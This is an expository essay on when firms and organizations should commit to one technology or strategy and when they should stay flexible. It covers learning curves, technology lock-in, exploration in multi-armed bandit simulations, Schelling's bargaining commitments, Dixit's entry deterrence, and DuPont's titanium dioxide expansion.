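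The model compares commitment with hedging, but it leaves out most of what the case for flexibility relies on. In the two-period version, the decision-maker fixes production for both periods at the start and can't revise it after seeing how costs turn out. Way and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the cost of adjusting a portfolio of technologies may be so high that decision-makers are largely committed anyway. That may be reasonable for power stations, but it poorly describes a firm that could drop a failing product after six months.

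### Locking in the wrong option

The main objection to commitment is that learning can entrench a bad choice. If an inferior technology gets ahead, people's experience with it makes it cheaper than a superior one that nobody has practiced using, and each further use widens the gap.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled this with buyers who arrive one at a time and each take whichever technology is best at that moment. In an example with invented numbers, technology A gives its first buyer a payoff of 10 and improves by 0.1 with every sale, while B starts at 8 and improves by 0.3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A better for the next buyer, so every later buyer chooses A too. After 100 sales, A offers 20 and B still offers 8. If those buyers had all chosen B, it would now offer 38. A subsidy for B of slightly more than 2 would have won over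 the first buyer, but the next buyer would need more than 12.

When buyers differ, luck can decide which technology wins. In Arthur's main model, half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each type prefers its favorite by 2, and each technology improves by 0.1 per sale. At first each type buys its favorite. But once one technology is more than 20 sales ahead, its lead outweighs the other type's preference, and everyone buys it from then on. A random sequence of buyers is practically certain to produce such a lead, on average after about 400 sales. Knowing the buyers' preferences and the rates of improvement is therefore not enough to predict the winner. *W. Brian Arthur* of the Santa Fe Institute recounts that Alfred Marshall suspected as much in 1890, when he wrote that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start."

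Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that an economy can get stuck on a path that may be inefficient and is hard to change with standard taxes or subsidies. He adds that expectations can make this worse when buyers choose a technology because they expect others to.

The historical evidence is weaker than the theory. In the 1983 paper, Arthur suggests that gasoline cars beat steam cars because of a small lead gained between 1896 and 1898. He cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam engine for cars could match the weight and fuel cost of a conventional one. Steam might have done as well with equal development, but the study doesn't establish that. His other famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, relies on reports that a rival layout is 35% faster, and economists have since disputed those reports. He also gives cases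 in which no technology took over. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton, and no single way of generating power took over because most become more expensive as their use increases.

Arthur thinks lock-in most commonly arises when people adopt a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it too closely to switch. His examples include the narrow gauge of British railways. This kind of lock-in is a more serious problem for anyone who commits in a changing environment, because it can happen even when the original choice was sound.

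Some of the inefficiency Arthur describes arises because each buyer ignores the benefit to later buyers. A single firm that reaps those later benefits would have a reason to start with B despite its lower initial payoff. Cowan's *Tortoises and Hares* (1991) models a process in which one authority makes all the choices between technologies of unknown merit. Central control raises the expected value of the process, but one technology still comes to dominate, and it isn't necessarily the best. As Way and colleagues explain, early bad luck with a good technology can rationally lead the authority to drop it. The authority then learns nothing more about that technology, while the one in use keeps improving.

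### Hedging may bring neither option down its curve

A producer can hedge against locking in the wrong technology by splitting its output evenly between two. It then gets only half as much practice with each, which slows the cost reductions that make commitment attractive.

Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, analyze repeated choices, up to a fixed deadline, among options that improve with use at a constant or diminishing rate. In one of their examples, two options look identical for the first half of the available time. With 100 uses in total, for instance, each option's payoff could rise by 0.01 per use, but option A's would stop at 0.5 after 50 uses while option B's kept rising.

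| Policy | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| B throughout | 50.5 |
| A throughout | 37.75 |
| A for 50 uses, then B | 25.5 |
| Half and half | 25.5 |

It is too late to switch by the time anyone can tell that A is the worse option, because the user would have to start from the beginning with B. Hedging does no better than switching late. Even the unluckiest committed user gets about 48% more than the hedger, and a user who picks an option at random and stays with it gets 44.1 on average. The hedger also does no better when only the highest single payoff matters, reaching 0.5, the same as a user who stayed with A. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) applies this measure where the aim is to identify the best option.

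With many options, even a good policy can fall far short of what hindsight would have achieved. Blum and Ravichandran prove that for *k* options no method can guarantee more than 1/√*k* of the best possible total, up to a constant factor. Their proof uses a deliberately hard example in which all the options look alike until someone has spent 1/√*k* of the available time on one of them. With 100 options, each test takes a tenth of the time, so nobody can test more than ten properly, and the good option is probably among the other ninety.

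The recommended method comes close to this limit, provided the user knows roughly how good the best option can become. The user picks an option at random, stays with it while its payoff grows at some minimum rate, and otherwise drops it for good and picks another. A method without randomness can guarantee only about 1/*k*. The user works on one option at a time instead of hedging across several, but the commitment depends on continued progress. In practice, a firm could commit fully to one process and decide in advance how fast costs must fall for it to continue.

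In this analysis, payoffs depend only on how often someone has used an option. It leaves out outside changes that make experience worthless and single shocks that ruin the user. When such shocks are large, the variance in Way and colleagues' model is again a reason to hedge, even though hedging slows learning.

### How many doublings fit in before the next change

Learning takes time, so a commitment based on it needs enough output before conditions change. Wright's law gives the required amount. Suppose a specialized process initially costs 50% more per unit than a general-purpose method whose cost stays constant. The producer starts with one unit of experience and makes one unit a year. Each change in the market resets the producer's experience to one unit.

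The process has to become cheaper than the general-purpose method and then stay in use long enough to make up for the expensive early units. The right-hand columns of the table show how long this takes if the producer puts all its output into one process or splits it equally between two.

| Learning rate | Doublings to match the unit cost | Doublings to recover the early losses | Years, one process | Years, two processes |
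|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9 | 9.4 | 668 | 1,336 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 5.2 | 36 | 72 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

If the market changes every ten years and the learning rate is 20%, the committed producer recovers its losses after about six years and gains for nearly four more. The producer with two processes never recovers its losses, so it would have done better with the general-purpose method, which needs no practice. Both producers come out ahead at a learning rate of 30%, and neither does at 10%.

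High volume can compensate for a short interval between changes. At a learning rate of 10%, a producer that makes four units a year instead of one needs only nine years between changes, not 36. A large firm may therefore sensibly commit to a process that a small competitor should avoid, even though both face the same market changes.

Halving the time between changes cuts learning by less than half, because the early doublings come quickly. A producer completes 3.2 doublings in eight years and 2.3 in four. The difference can still be decisive, since at a learning rate of 20% the producer recovers its early losses in eight years but not in four. If some experience survives the change, the required interval is shorter.

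Even in calm conditions, it isn't right to keep one process forever. In the model of *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994), the gains from practice on any one technology are bounded, so output can keep growing in the long run only if the producer repeatedly moves to better technologies. Each move destroys part of the expertise it has built up. Under Wright's law the gains never stop, but they slow down a great deal. The producer in the table completes its first three doublings in seven years and needs another eight for the fourth, so a better technology that arrives in year seven competes with much slower improvement in the old process than one that arrives in year one.

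## The case for using what is known when change is frequent

Practice lowers the cost of a process, but an organization first has to try things to find out which process is worth practicing. A change in the market can then make its conclusions wrong. Several simulations of organizational learning suggest that, contrary to the usual view, organizations should try new things less often when their markets change frequently, because anything they discover will soon be out of date too.

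### March's case for exploring

The debate goes back to March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), which contrasted exploitation with exploration. Exploration means trying alternatives whose value is uncertain. March thought organizations drift towards exploitation because its rewards come sooner and more reliably. Engineers who refine an existing product see results within months, whereas basic research may take years, often fails, and may benefit another department. Each improvement also makes the familiar activity more rewarding, so an organization can lock itself into an inferior method, much as Arthur's buyers lock in an inferior technology.

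March illustrated the danger with a simulation. The world has 30 features, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty people hold a belief about each feature (1, −1 or no opinion), and the organization has an official view, which March calls its code. In each period, people who disagree with the code adopt its view with some probability. The organization also revises the code towards the majority opinion of the members who are right about more features than the code is. Nobody observes the world directly, so members and the organization learn only from each other, and learning stops once they all agree, whether or not they are right.

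In this model, fast learners end up knowing less. If members adopt the code quickly, the organization soon has nobody left who disagrees with it and could correct it. (This result has limits. Miller and Martignoni (2016), in *Organizational learning with forgetting*, added forgetting to this kind of model and found that slower learning is not always better.)

March then gave each feature a 2% chance of flipping in each period. If the membership never changes, the code becomes more accurate at first and then deteriorates until it is no better than guessing. Once everyone agrees, nobody's beliefs change, so a belief that was right when learning stopped has only a 56% chance of being right 50 periods later. The organization avoids this decline if each member has a 10% chance of leaving in each period and a newcomer with random beliefs replaces anyone who leaves. The newcomers know less on average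 than the people they replace, but they are sometimes right where the code is wrong.

March's result supports some exploration in a changing world, but it doesn't show that faster change calls for more of it, because he compared turnover with no turnover at only one rate of change. No one in his model earns anything, so exploring doesn't reduce anyone's income. March himself recognized that change "makes adaptation essential, but it also makes learning from experience difficult."

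### Ten options that change without warning

Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, tested the stronger claim. In their model, an organization repeatedly chooses one of ten options, such as ten ways of pricing a product. Each option has its own chance of success, which the organization can learn about only by choosing it. A success earns 1 and a failure loses 1. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with different odds. Unlike in Blum and Ravichandran's bandit problem, the options don't improve with use.

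Posen and Levinthal drew the ten success rates from a Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetrical hump between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. An organization that chose at random would succeed 50% of the time, while one that always chose the best of its ten options would succeed about 83%.

Every organization starts out believing that each option succeeds half the time. From then on, its belief about an option is the average of all its results with that option. It chooses according to a softmax rule, under which the probability of picking option *i* is proportional to

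exp(10*q*ᵢ/τ),

where *q*ᵢ is the believed success rate and τ sets how much the organization explores. Suppose it believes that its favorite succeeds 80% of the time and the other nine options 50%. With τ near 0 it always picks the favorite. With τ = 0.5 it does so 98% of the time, and with τ = 1 only 69% of the time. This is more sensible than exploring completely at random, because the organization tries promising alternatives more often than hopeless ones.

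Each period also has some chance of a shock, between 0 and 32%. When a shock occurs, each option has a 50% chance of getting a new success rate from the same distribution. The organization gets no notice of a shock before or after it happens. An option's success rate lasts 400 periods on average when the chance of a shock is 0.5% per period, 25 periods when it is 8%, and about six when it is 32%.

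Posen and Levinthal simulated 25,000 organizations for 500 periods, divided equally among five values of τ, which sets how much an organization explores, from almost 0 to 1. Without shocks, moderate exploration was best. Organizations with τ = 0.5 accumulated an average payoff of 280, equivalent to succeeding 78% of the time. Those with τ = 1 formed more accurate beliefs about the ten options but used those beliefs less, because they switched options about every second period. Fitting a curve to the five results gave an estimated best τ of 0.56.

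The best τ was higher with very rare shocks than with none, but it fell over most of the range as shocks became more frequent. Posen and Levinthal agree with March that an organization should explore more with a 2% chance of change than with none, but they disagree with readers who extend that conclusion to much faster change. The choice of τ also mattered less and less once the chance of a shock exceeded 0.5%, and beyond 32% it made no difference to earnings.

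They got similar results in several variations, including one where organizations update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and one where organizations go out of business when their earnings fall below zero. They also cite an economic model by Keller and Rady (1999) in which a monopolist may experiment less when demand switches more often between two states.

### Two effects of turbulence on knowledge

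Posen and Levinthal explain the rise and fall of the best τ with two effects. Change makes old knowledge less valuable, so an organization gives up less when it sets that knowledge aside to look for something better. But change also shortens the useful life of whatever the organization finds.

To measure the two effects, they stopped some organizations from updating their beliefs after period 400 and checked how accurate those beliefs were in period 500. The drop in accuracy shows how much old knowledge the shocks destroyed. The gap between these organizations and others that kept learning shows how much the new learning added. As the chance of a shock rose from 0 to 1%, old knowledge lost its value quickly, so organizations gave up less by exploring. Beyond 1%, the damage to old knowledge leveled off, while the gains from new learning grew more slowly, then leveled off and finally declined.

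A rough calculation with the same distribution shows how the effects compare. Suppose a familiar option succeeds 70% of the time, and the organization considers trying a new option ten times. The new option succeeds 50% of the time on average, so the organization expects to lose two successes during the trials. There is a 22% chance that the new option is better. Even if the trials revealed its true success rate exactly, the average gain afterward would be about 0.023 successes per period, counting the cases in which the organization doesn't switch. The discovery would therefore have to last 87 periods to make up for the two lost successes. It lasts 100 periods on average when the chance of a shock is 2%, which makes the trials just worthwhile, but only 50 when the chance is 4%, which is too short.

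Suppose there is an even chance that a shock has already reset the familiar option. Its expected success rate falls to 60%, so the ten trials lose one success instead of two, and the average gain from them rises to 0.051 per period. That gain makes up for the loss in 20 periods, so the trials are worthwhile even with an 8% chance of a shock. Doubt about the old option thus encourages exploration, as March's readers would expect. But with a 32% chance of a shock, an option's success rate lasts about six periods, which is less time than the trials take. The trials are then not worthwhile, however much doubt there is about the old option.

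This also explains why τ hardly matters when shocks are very frequent. Little of what an organization knows or discovers stays useful for long, so exploiters and explorers both succeed about half the time. Posen and Levinthal add that the only cost of exploring in their model is forgone earnings. If exploring also required spending money, as it usually does, an organization facing very frequent shocks would do better to explore too little than too much.

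### Why organizations search more without deciding to

An organization can start to experiment more even though its strategy, τ, stays the same. The organization above has a belief of 80% in its favorite option and 50% in each of the others. At τ = 0.5, it tries something other than its favorite 2% of the time. If a shock hurts the favorite and the organization's belief in it falls to 60%, it tries something else 55% of the time.

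Repeated shocks make an organization see less difference between its options, because good options disappoint and neglected ones may turn out to have improved. In Posen and Levinthal's simulation, the variance of an organization's beliefs across options was nearly a third lower with an 8% chance of a shock than with none, and the organization switched more often as a result. They call this an action bias. A manager who responds to a changing market by ordering more experiments may be adding to an increase in experimentation that has already happened.

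Shocks can also make the average option better or worse instead of only reshuffling the ten. Posen and Levinthal held the chance of a shock at 5%, let the average drift up or down, and found that the best τ was higher when options were improving. Their example of an improving market is data storage after flash memory became fast enough. Flash hurt makers of spinning disks but opened up more new uses than it closed.

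The reason is that an organization mostly sees the results of its favorite option and seldom looks at the others. When every option improves, the organization becomes more attached to its favorite and searches less, just when the others have become better too, so it has to make a deliberate effort to explore. When every option gets worse, its favorite gives poor results, and the organization starts searching among alternatives that have also deteriorated. Poor results are therefore a weaker reason to try something new than they appear if the whole industry is having them.

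### Discarding stale evidence

LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, identified a serious handicap of the organizations in this simulation, which is that they never forget anything. An organization that has tried an option 100 times gives the next result a weight of only about 1%, even if a shock has made the first 100 results irrelevant. If the option succeeded 80 times out of 100 and a shock then cut its success rate to 30%, the average would take another 150 trials to fall to 50%. An organization that always picked its favorite might therefore stay with a bad option for 150 periods. With a 2% chance of a shock in each period, the option would probably change again before then.

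This affects how to interpret τ. More exploration can compensate for beliefs that barely change, so some of the exploration that looked optimal in the original simulation may only have made up for a poor method of updating beliefs.

LiCalzi and Marchiori gave their organizations two ways to forget. In the simpler one, an organization with at least 30 results for its current option compares the older half with the newer half. It then deletes the older half with a probability equal to the difference in success rates, so a fall from 80% to 40% gives a 40% chance of deletion. In the fuller version, an organization that deletes old results also resets its belief to a neutral 50% for every option it hasn't tried since the previous deletion. Deleting old results helps it leave an option that has gone bad, and resetting its beliefs gives it a reason to look again at options it once rejected.

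Neither version requires knowing how often shocks occur. The drawback is that they sometimes forget needlessly in calm conditions, when the two halves of the results differ by luck. If an option steadily succeeds 80% of the time and each half contains 15 results, the success rates of the two halves differ by about 12 percentage points on average. Even so, when there were no shocks, the forgetful organizations did about as well as the original ones.

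Organizations that forgot did consistently better when there were shocks. LiCalzi and Marchiori extended the runs from 500 periods to 5,000 because they thought 500 were too few to show where the learners settle. Over 5,000 periods, with τ = 0.5, the original organizations succeeded about 60% of the time when shocks were rarest and about 50%, no better than guessing, when shocks were most frequent. Organizations that forgot stayed above 50% even under intense turbulence, and the fuller version did better in the long run than the simpler one.

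LiCalzi and Marchiori also searched for the best τ in steps of 0.01 instead of using a curve through five points. Over 5,000 periods, the best τ declined as shocks became more frequent, and the initial rise that Posen and Levinthal reported disappeared once the case with no shocks was excluded. Over 500 periods, it was roughly flat under the simpler version and declined overall under the fuller one. They conclude that turbulence systematically lowers the best level of deliberate exploration, which is a stronger claim than the one they set out to criticize.

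Forgetting makes an organization search more at any given τ, because its preferred option loses its lead sooner. The organization can therefore use a lower τ without becoming rigid. At τ = 0.5, organizations of every type switched options more often as shocks became more frequent.

### Slow learning instead of deliberate exploration

More recent work goes further and almost does away with deliberate exploration. In Levinthal and Schliesmann (2025), in *Cautious Exploitation*, one of the original researchers revisits the problem with organizations that give the latest result a constant weight φ:

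new belief = old belief + φ × (result − old belief),

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Old results fade gradually, so no separate rule for deleting them is necessary.

The best combination was a low φ of 0.1 with τ = 0, which means the organization always picks the option it currently thinks best. Suppose it believes its favorite succeeds 80% of the time and the alternatives succeed 50% of the time. One failure lowers its belief in the favorite to 72%, and it takes five failures in a row to bring that belief below 50%, at which point the organization switches. If the favorite really does succeed 80% of the time, the probability of five straight failures is about 1 in 3,000. With φ = 0.3, two in a row are enough, and the probability of that is 1 in 25. A slow learner therefore rarely abandons a good option because of bad luck, but still leaves one that has deteriorated.

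With ten options and 100 periods, this policy earned about 11% less than always choosing the best option. Organizations that averaged all their results earned about 12% less, even at their best τ. The difference is small but surprising, because averaging gives the most accurate estimates possible in a world without shocks.

With 100 options, cautious exploiters lost about 21%, while equally slow learners with a high τ lost about 44%. The cautious exploiters typically tried only seven or eight options and settled on one better than roughly 90% of the rest. They did better because they stayed with a good option once they had it. Nearly all of those using one of the ten best options in period 99 chose it again in period 100, compared with fewer than 5% of the slow learners with a high τ.

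Levinthal and Schliesmann then added the shocks from the 2012 simulation. The best τ stayed close to 0 at every shock frequency. The best φ rose to 0.3 when the chance of a shock was 32%, but an organization that kept φ at 0.1 lost only about one percentage point more (31% against 30%).

The table shows the results on the same scale. The first three rows cover runs of 500 periods and the last covers runs of 100.

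| How the organization forms its beliefs | Best τ without shocks | Best τ as shocks become more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all results | 0.56 | Rises, then falls |
| Deletes old results for its current option | 0.45 | Roughly flat |
| Also resets beliefs about neglected options | 0.40 | Falls overall |
| Gives the latest result a constant weight | About 0 | Stays about 0 |

The better an organization is at discarding old evidence, the less it needs to explore on purpose. The fall in the best τ in the 2012 simulation depends on how organizations update their beliefs, so it is less fundamental than it seemed. The weaker claim, that frequent change alone is not a reason to experiment more, has held after each change to the model.

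### When exploring still pays

In these bandit simulations, options get new success rates at random and without any trend, except in the runs where Posen and Levinthal let the average option drift up or down. Stieglitz, Knudsen and Becker (2016), in *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments*, separated the frequency, size and direction of change. Frequent changes of direction undermined exploration and gave inert organizations the advantage. Greater variance, persistent trends, and large, rare shocks favored exploration.

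These results fit the two effects of turbulence on knowledge. If the market moves steadily in one direction, a discovery made this year remains a useful guide to next year. After a large, rare shock, old knowledge may be worthless, but new knowledge will last. An organization facing frequent reversals has neither advantage, so Stieglitz and colleagues recommend that it concentrate on actions that perform well on average across market conditions.

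They also found that the best-performing organizations in dynamic environments were generally more inert than less successful ones. Success could partly cause this inertia, since an organization that happens to find a good option early has less reason to switch. Hannan and Freeman also see advantages in inertia, but their structural inertia theory starts from the difficulty of changing an organization at all.

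Where an organization explores also matters. In the ten-option model, no option is closer to the current one than any other, but Srikanth and Ungureanu (2025), in *Organizational adaptation in dynamic environments*, distinguish how much firms explore from where they explore. They find that as change increases, the best amount of exploration depends on how strongly the perceived attractiveness of the options influences a firm's choices, and that when firms do explore, they should choose options further from what they do now. A firm in a fast-changing market might sensibly run few experiments, each very different from its current practice.

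Deliberate exploration is also valuable when results are easy to interpret. Levinthal and Schliesmann tested this with 100 options that each paid a fixed amount instead of succeeding or failing by chance. An organization that always picks its favorite stops at the first option that pays more than 0.5, the amount it expects from the untried ones. On average it settles for about 0.69, although the best of the 100 options pays about 0.95. Moderate exploration performed best. A chemist who can measure exactly how well a new catalyst works should therefore keep looking longer than a manager who must judge a new sales strategy from two quarters of noisy results.

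Many decisions also come in stages, unlike the repeated choice in a bandit problem. *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation* (Fang and Levinthal, 2009) shows that always acting on the best current estimate in multistage problems can lead to a lower expected payoff than a less aggressive rule, even if the estimates are unbiased. Exploratory behavior in these problems is valuable beyond what the organization learns from it.

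Competition can also raise the value of exploring. In a second model, March considers organizations that benefit only if they are the best in a group. With a single rival, a higher average performance always improves an organization's chances, and variability makes no difference. Variability matters more as the number of rivals grows, and with very many rivals, an organization with erratic results can be more likely to come first than a steadier one with a higher average. A start-up in a crowded market where one firm takes nearly all the sales may therefore be right to try something unlikely to work, even if cautious exploitation would earn more on average.

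### Experimenting less is not the same as committing

The successful exploiters in these simulations use what they know without committing to it. An organization that no longer thinks its preferred option is best can switch in the next period without penalty, since it has no machines to scrap or staff to retrain. Much of the strength of cautious exploitation comes from this freedom to put everything into one option and leave when it stops working.

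Removing the freedom to switch options makes a large difference. Suppose an organization starts with the best of its ten options and can never leave it. No organization in the simulations knew which option was best. Under the same shocks, this organization's average success rate over 500 periods would be as follows.

| Chance of a shock per period | Average life of an option's success rate | Success rate if the organization can't leave |
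|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 83% |
| 0.5% | 400 periods | 69% |
| 2% | 100 periods | 57% |
| 8% | 25 periods | 52% |
| 32% | 6 periods | 50% |

Irreversible commitment does well only when change is rare, which is nearly the opposite of the finding about exploration. With an 8% chance of a shock, an organization that commits to the best option at the start does barely better than one that chooses at random every time.

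Very frequent change could still favor commitment. The freedom to switch is worth less when no option stays good for long, so a modest gain from staying put can outweigh it. With a 32% chance of a shock, Levinthal and Schliesmann's exploiters lose about 30% compared with always choosing the best option, so they succeed about 58% of the time. Over the same 100 periods, an organization that starts with the best option and can't leave it succeeds about 52% of the time. If commitment lowered its costs enough to make each success worth 12% more, it would earn as much as the exploiters. (If it started with a random option, it would need 16%.) The options in these models don't improve with use, so this gain would have to come from something else, such as economies of scale or learning-by-doing.

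Existing switching costs also make experiments less worthwhile. In the earlier arithmetic, ten trials of an untried option lost two successes, which took 87 periods to make up. If setting up the trials loses another five successes, making up the total takes about 305 periods. A firm with expensive, inflexible equipment should therefore experiment less than a firm without it, but this doesn't mean it was right to buy the equipment.

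Exploration can even require more commitment than exploitation. Posen and Levinthal use the example of the US car market after 2007, when oil prices rose and the housing market collapsed. General Motors invested heavily in the Volt, its plug-in car, and cut back on mid-size fuel-efficient models to pay for it. By the time the Volt went on sale in 2010, oil had become cheaper and buyers had less money. Ford shifted some of its resources towards what it already knew, with turbocharged engines and an American version of its European Fiesta, while continuing some work on electric vehicles. Posen and Levinthal treat this as evidence for exploitation, though they concede that later rises in fuel prices may have made GM's investment worthwhile. But the example supports flexibility about as well as it supports using what is known, because GM had sunk years of spending into one uncertain path, while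 Ford's choice left it freer to adjust.

A better argument for accepting some rigidity is that it gives employees more reason to learn their tasks well. Swank, in *Task‐Specific Human Capital and Organizational Inertia*, uses a two-period model in which employees decide whether to become better at their present tasks. The more likely the tasks are to change, the less reason employees have to improve at them. Suppose that learning a task properly takes effort worth 3 to an employee and brings a benefit of 5 next year if the task is still there. At a 50% chance of a change, the expected benefit is 2.5, so the employee doesn't learn it. If the employer can credibly reduce that chance to 20%, the expected benefit is 4, and the employee does. An employer who can reorganize at will may therefore end up with a less skilled workforce than one who can't.

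## The case for commitment: rivals respond to it

In Swank's model, employees learn a task only if they expect their employer to keep it. Competitors also act on what they expect a firm to do, and a firm that can't retreat may persuade them to give way. Giving up options can then benefit the firm even if it doesn't lower its costs or help it learn.

### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer can't just claim that $16,000 is his limit. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, so he would walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. A $2,000 penalty would be too small,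 because the buyer would still pay up to $18,000 and the seller could hold out for that.

The seller has to know about the bet, or the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The bet also has to be hard to undo. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller might pay him a small sum to release the buyer. Bets with many people would be harder to cancel. And the buyer has to commit before the seller does. If the seller has already committed to taking no less than $19,000, the bet only prevents a sale.

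Schelling thought that union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members before wage talks. If the members would throw out any leader who settled for less than $2 an hour, management faces a strike that the leaders can no longer prevent. He admits that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic deliberately. In a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he thought of the idea as a graduate student and then kept seeing it in foreign-aid and military negotiations. The argument doesn't require the bargainer to be human, so it could also apply to artificial agents that can bind themselves.

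### Capacity that makes a threat believable

An established firm might threaten to flood the market if a competitor enters. The threat alone isn't believable, because once the competitor has entered, flooding the market would hurt the established firm too. Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, showed that building capacity in advance can make the threat believable, because the firm has already paid for the capacity and can produce more at little further cost.

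Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, a unit of capacity costs 3, and running it costs nothing. If the established firm and a newcomer build at the same time, each makes 3 units and earns 9. If the established firm already has 5 units of capacity, it does best to use them all. The newcomer's best response is to make 2 units, which earn it 4. A newcomer that also has to pay 4.2 to enter will stay out. The established firm then sells its 5 units at a price of 7 and earns 20 after paying for the capacity, almost the 20.25 it would earn if nobody could enter.

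If entry costs only 3, a capacity of 5 isn't enough to keep the newcomer out. The established firm could build 6 units of capacity and threaten to use them all, in which case the newcomer would earn only 2.25 before paying the entry cost. But once the newcomer had entered, the established firm would earn more by making 5 units and leaving the sixth unit of capacity idle. The newcomer enters because it can predict this.

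Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity to deter entry. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit showed that this result relied on a threat the firm would have no reason to carry out. In Dixit's model, the firm deters a newcomer with capacity it would use if the newcomer entered.

### Committing before demand is known

Firms usually have to build before they know how much they can sell, so committing early means giving up information about demand. *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (Spencer and Brander, 1992) considers this trade-off for markets with few competitors. In a simple version, two firms produce at no cost and sell at a price of *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output and *a* is demand, which has a mean of 12 and a variance of σ².

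One firm can commit to an output *q* before anyone knows *a*. The rival chooses its output, (*a* − *q*)/2, after learning both *a* and *q*. The price is also (*a* − *q*)/2, so the committed firm earns *q*(12 − *q*)/2 on average. This is highest at *q* = 6, where the committed firm earns an average of 18 and the rival produces an average of 3 units.

If the firm waits instead, both firms learn *a* and choose at the same time. Each produces *a*/3 and earns *a*²/9, which averages 16 + σ²/9. Commitment is therefore better when σ² is below 18, which means a standard deviation below about 4.24 (35% of the mean). The formulas hold as long as *a* doesn't fall below 6.

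Committing helps a firm only because its rival reacts. A firm with no rival would earn 36 by committing to its best output and 36 + σ²/4 by waiting, so it should always wait.

Schelling's three conditions apply here too:

- If the rival can't see the commitment, it has no reason to cut its output. The committed firm then does best to make 4 units and earns 16, less than it would earn by waiting whenever demand is uncertain. If it made 6 units while the rival expected 4, it would earn only 12.
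- If the firm can easily reduce its output later, it will want to. With *a* = 12 and the rival making 3 units, cutting output from 6 to 4.5 would raise its earnings from 18 to 20.25. A rival that expects this won't hold back in the first place.
- If the rival has already committed to 6 units, the firm does best to make 3, which earn it 9 on average (or 9 + σ²/4 if it learns *a* before choosing).

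Commitment tolerates more uncertainty when the firm has a cost advantage. If the rival has to pay 1 for each unit and the firm still produces for free, the break-even standard deviation rises to about 4.60. For the firm with the higher cost, it falls to about 3.54. (Both figures assume that demand stays high enough for the two firms to keep producing.)

The example also assumes that the rival will produce less if the firm produces more. Firms that compete mainly on price may react differently. If a shop spends heavily on equipment that lowers its running costs, it will want to cut its prices, and a nearby shop may cut its own to keep its customers. The investment could then leave both shops with thinner margins. A firm therefore needs to know how its rival will respond, as well as whether the rival is watching.

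### DuPont's white pigment

In *Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, Ghemawat (1984) studied how DuPont may have used this strategy in the market for titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper and plastics. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1980), DuPont was the only producer that could make the pigment from low-grade ore by the chloride process. Around 1970, the price of high-grade ore rose sharply, and new pollution rules raised the costs of the older sulfate process. These changes suddenly gave DuPont a large cost advantage over all its competitors.

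In 1972 DuPont decided to expand fast enough to supply nearly all the growth in demand. It planned to raise its share of the US market from about 30% to 56% by 1980, and possibly to 65% by 1985. It enlarged two existing plants, refused to license its process, and planned a large new plant at De Lisle, Mississippi.

Demand then slumped, and in 1975 DuPont reconsidered. The lecture slides *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* give the staff's forecasts for a "maintain" strategy and two versions of a "growth" strategy.

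| Strategy | De Lisle opens | DuPont's share in 1985 | Rivals' expansion, 1975–81 | Discounted cash flow, 1975–84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | Postponed | 43% | 160,000 tons | $14 million |
| Growth, earlier start | Late 1978 | Under 55% | 110,000 tons | $53 million |
| Growth, later start | End of 1979 | 55% | 50,000 tons | $73 million |

DuPont's staff thus expected that if the company built the De Lisle plant, rivals would build much less and prices would be about 3% higher in the long run. DuPont went ahead with the plant.

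This looks like pre-emption, expanding first so that rivals find it unprofitable to expand. But a low-cost producer might want a new plant anyway. Ghemawat tried to separate the two motives by revaluing the growth strategy without the higher long-run prices. It was then worth less than the maintain strategy at discount rates of 13.2% or more. With the higher prices, it was worth more at any rate up to 19.6%. If DuPont's discount rate was between these two figures, growth was the better choice only because of the higher prices it expected.

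The slides treat this as almost certain because the safest corporate bonds were paying 7.3% to 8.8%. That seems too confident, since a company would want a higher return on a chemical plant than on a safe bond. But if DuPont was satisfied with 12%, the growth strategy was better even without the price increase.

The FTC was also less sure about DuPont's motive. A DuPont manager testified that the price difference came from a scenario in which several rivals expanded at once and created a glut. His staff had estimated the difference for 1985 and then extended it mechanically to 1992. The FTC concluded that much of the plan's projected advantage came from higher sales and from avoiding such a glut. It found that DuPont had clearly considered the effect on its rivals, but it could not find DuPont's conduct unreasonable, given the company's lower costs, its demand forecasts and the economies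 of scale of a large plant.

The internal documents are also partly advocacy. De Lisle was competing with other projects for money, and its supporters told senior managers that any delay would prompt rivals to expand. In their own working papers, they wrote that rivals were unlikely to expand if the delay lasted only a year.

No competitor began an expansion program in the years that followed, as DuPont had intended. But total consumption was about the same in 1977 as in 1972, so competitors had little reason to expand. DuPont had also estimated its rivals' returns on investment in 1972 at 3% to 12%, compared with 29% for itself. The rivals might not have expanded even if DuPont had never announced De Lisle. DuPont's pricing may also have held them back, since DuPont refused to follow several of their price increases, which left them with less money to invest.

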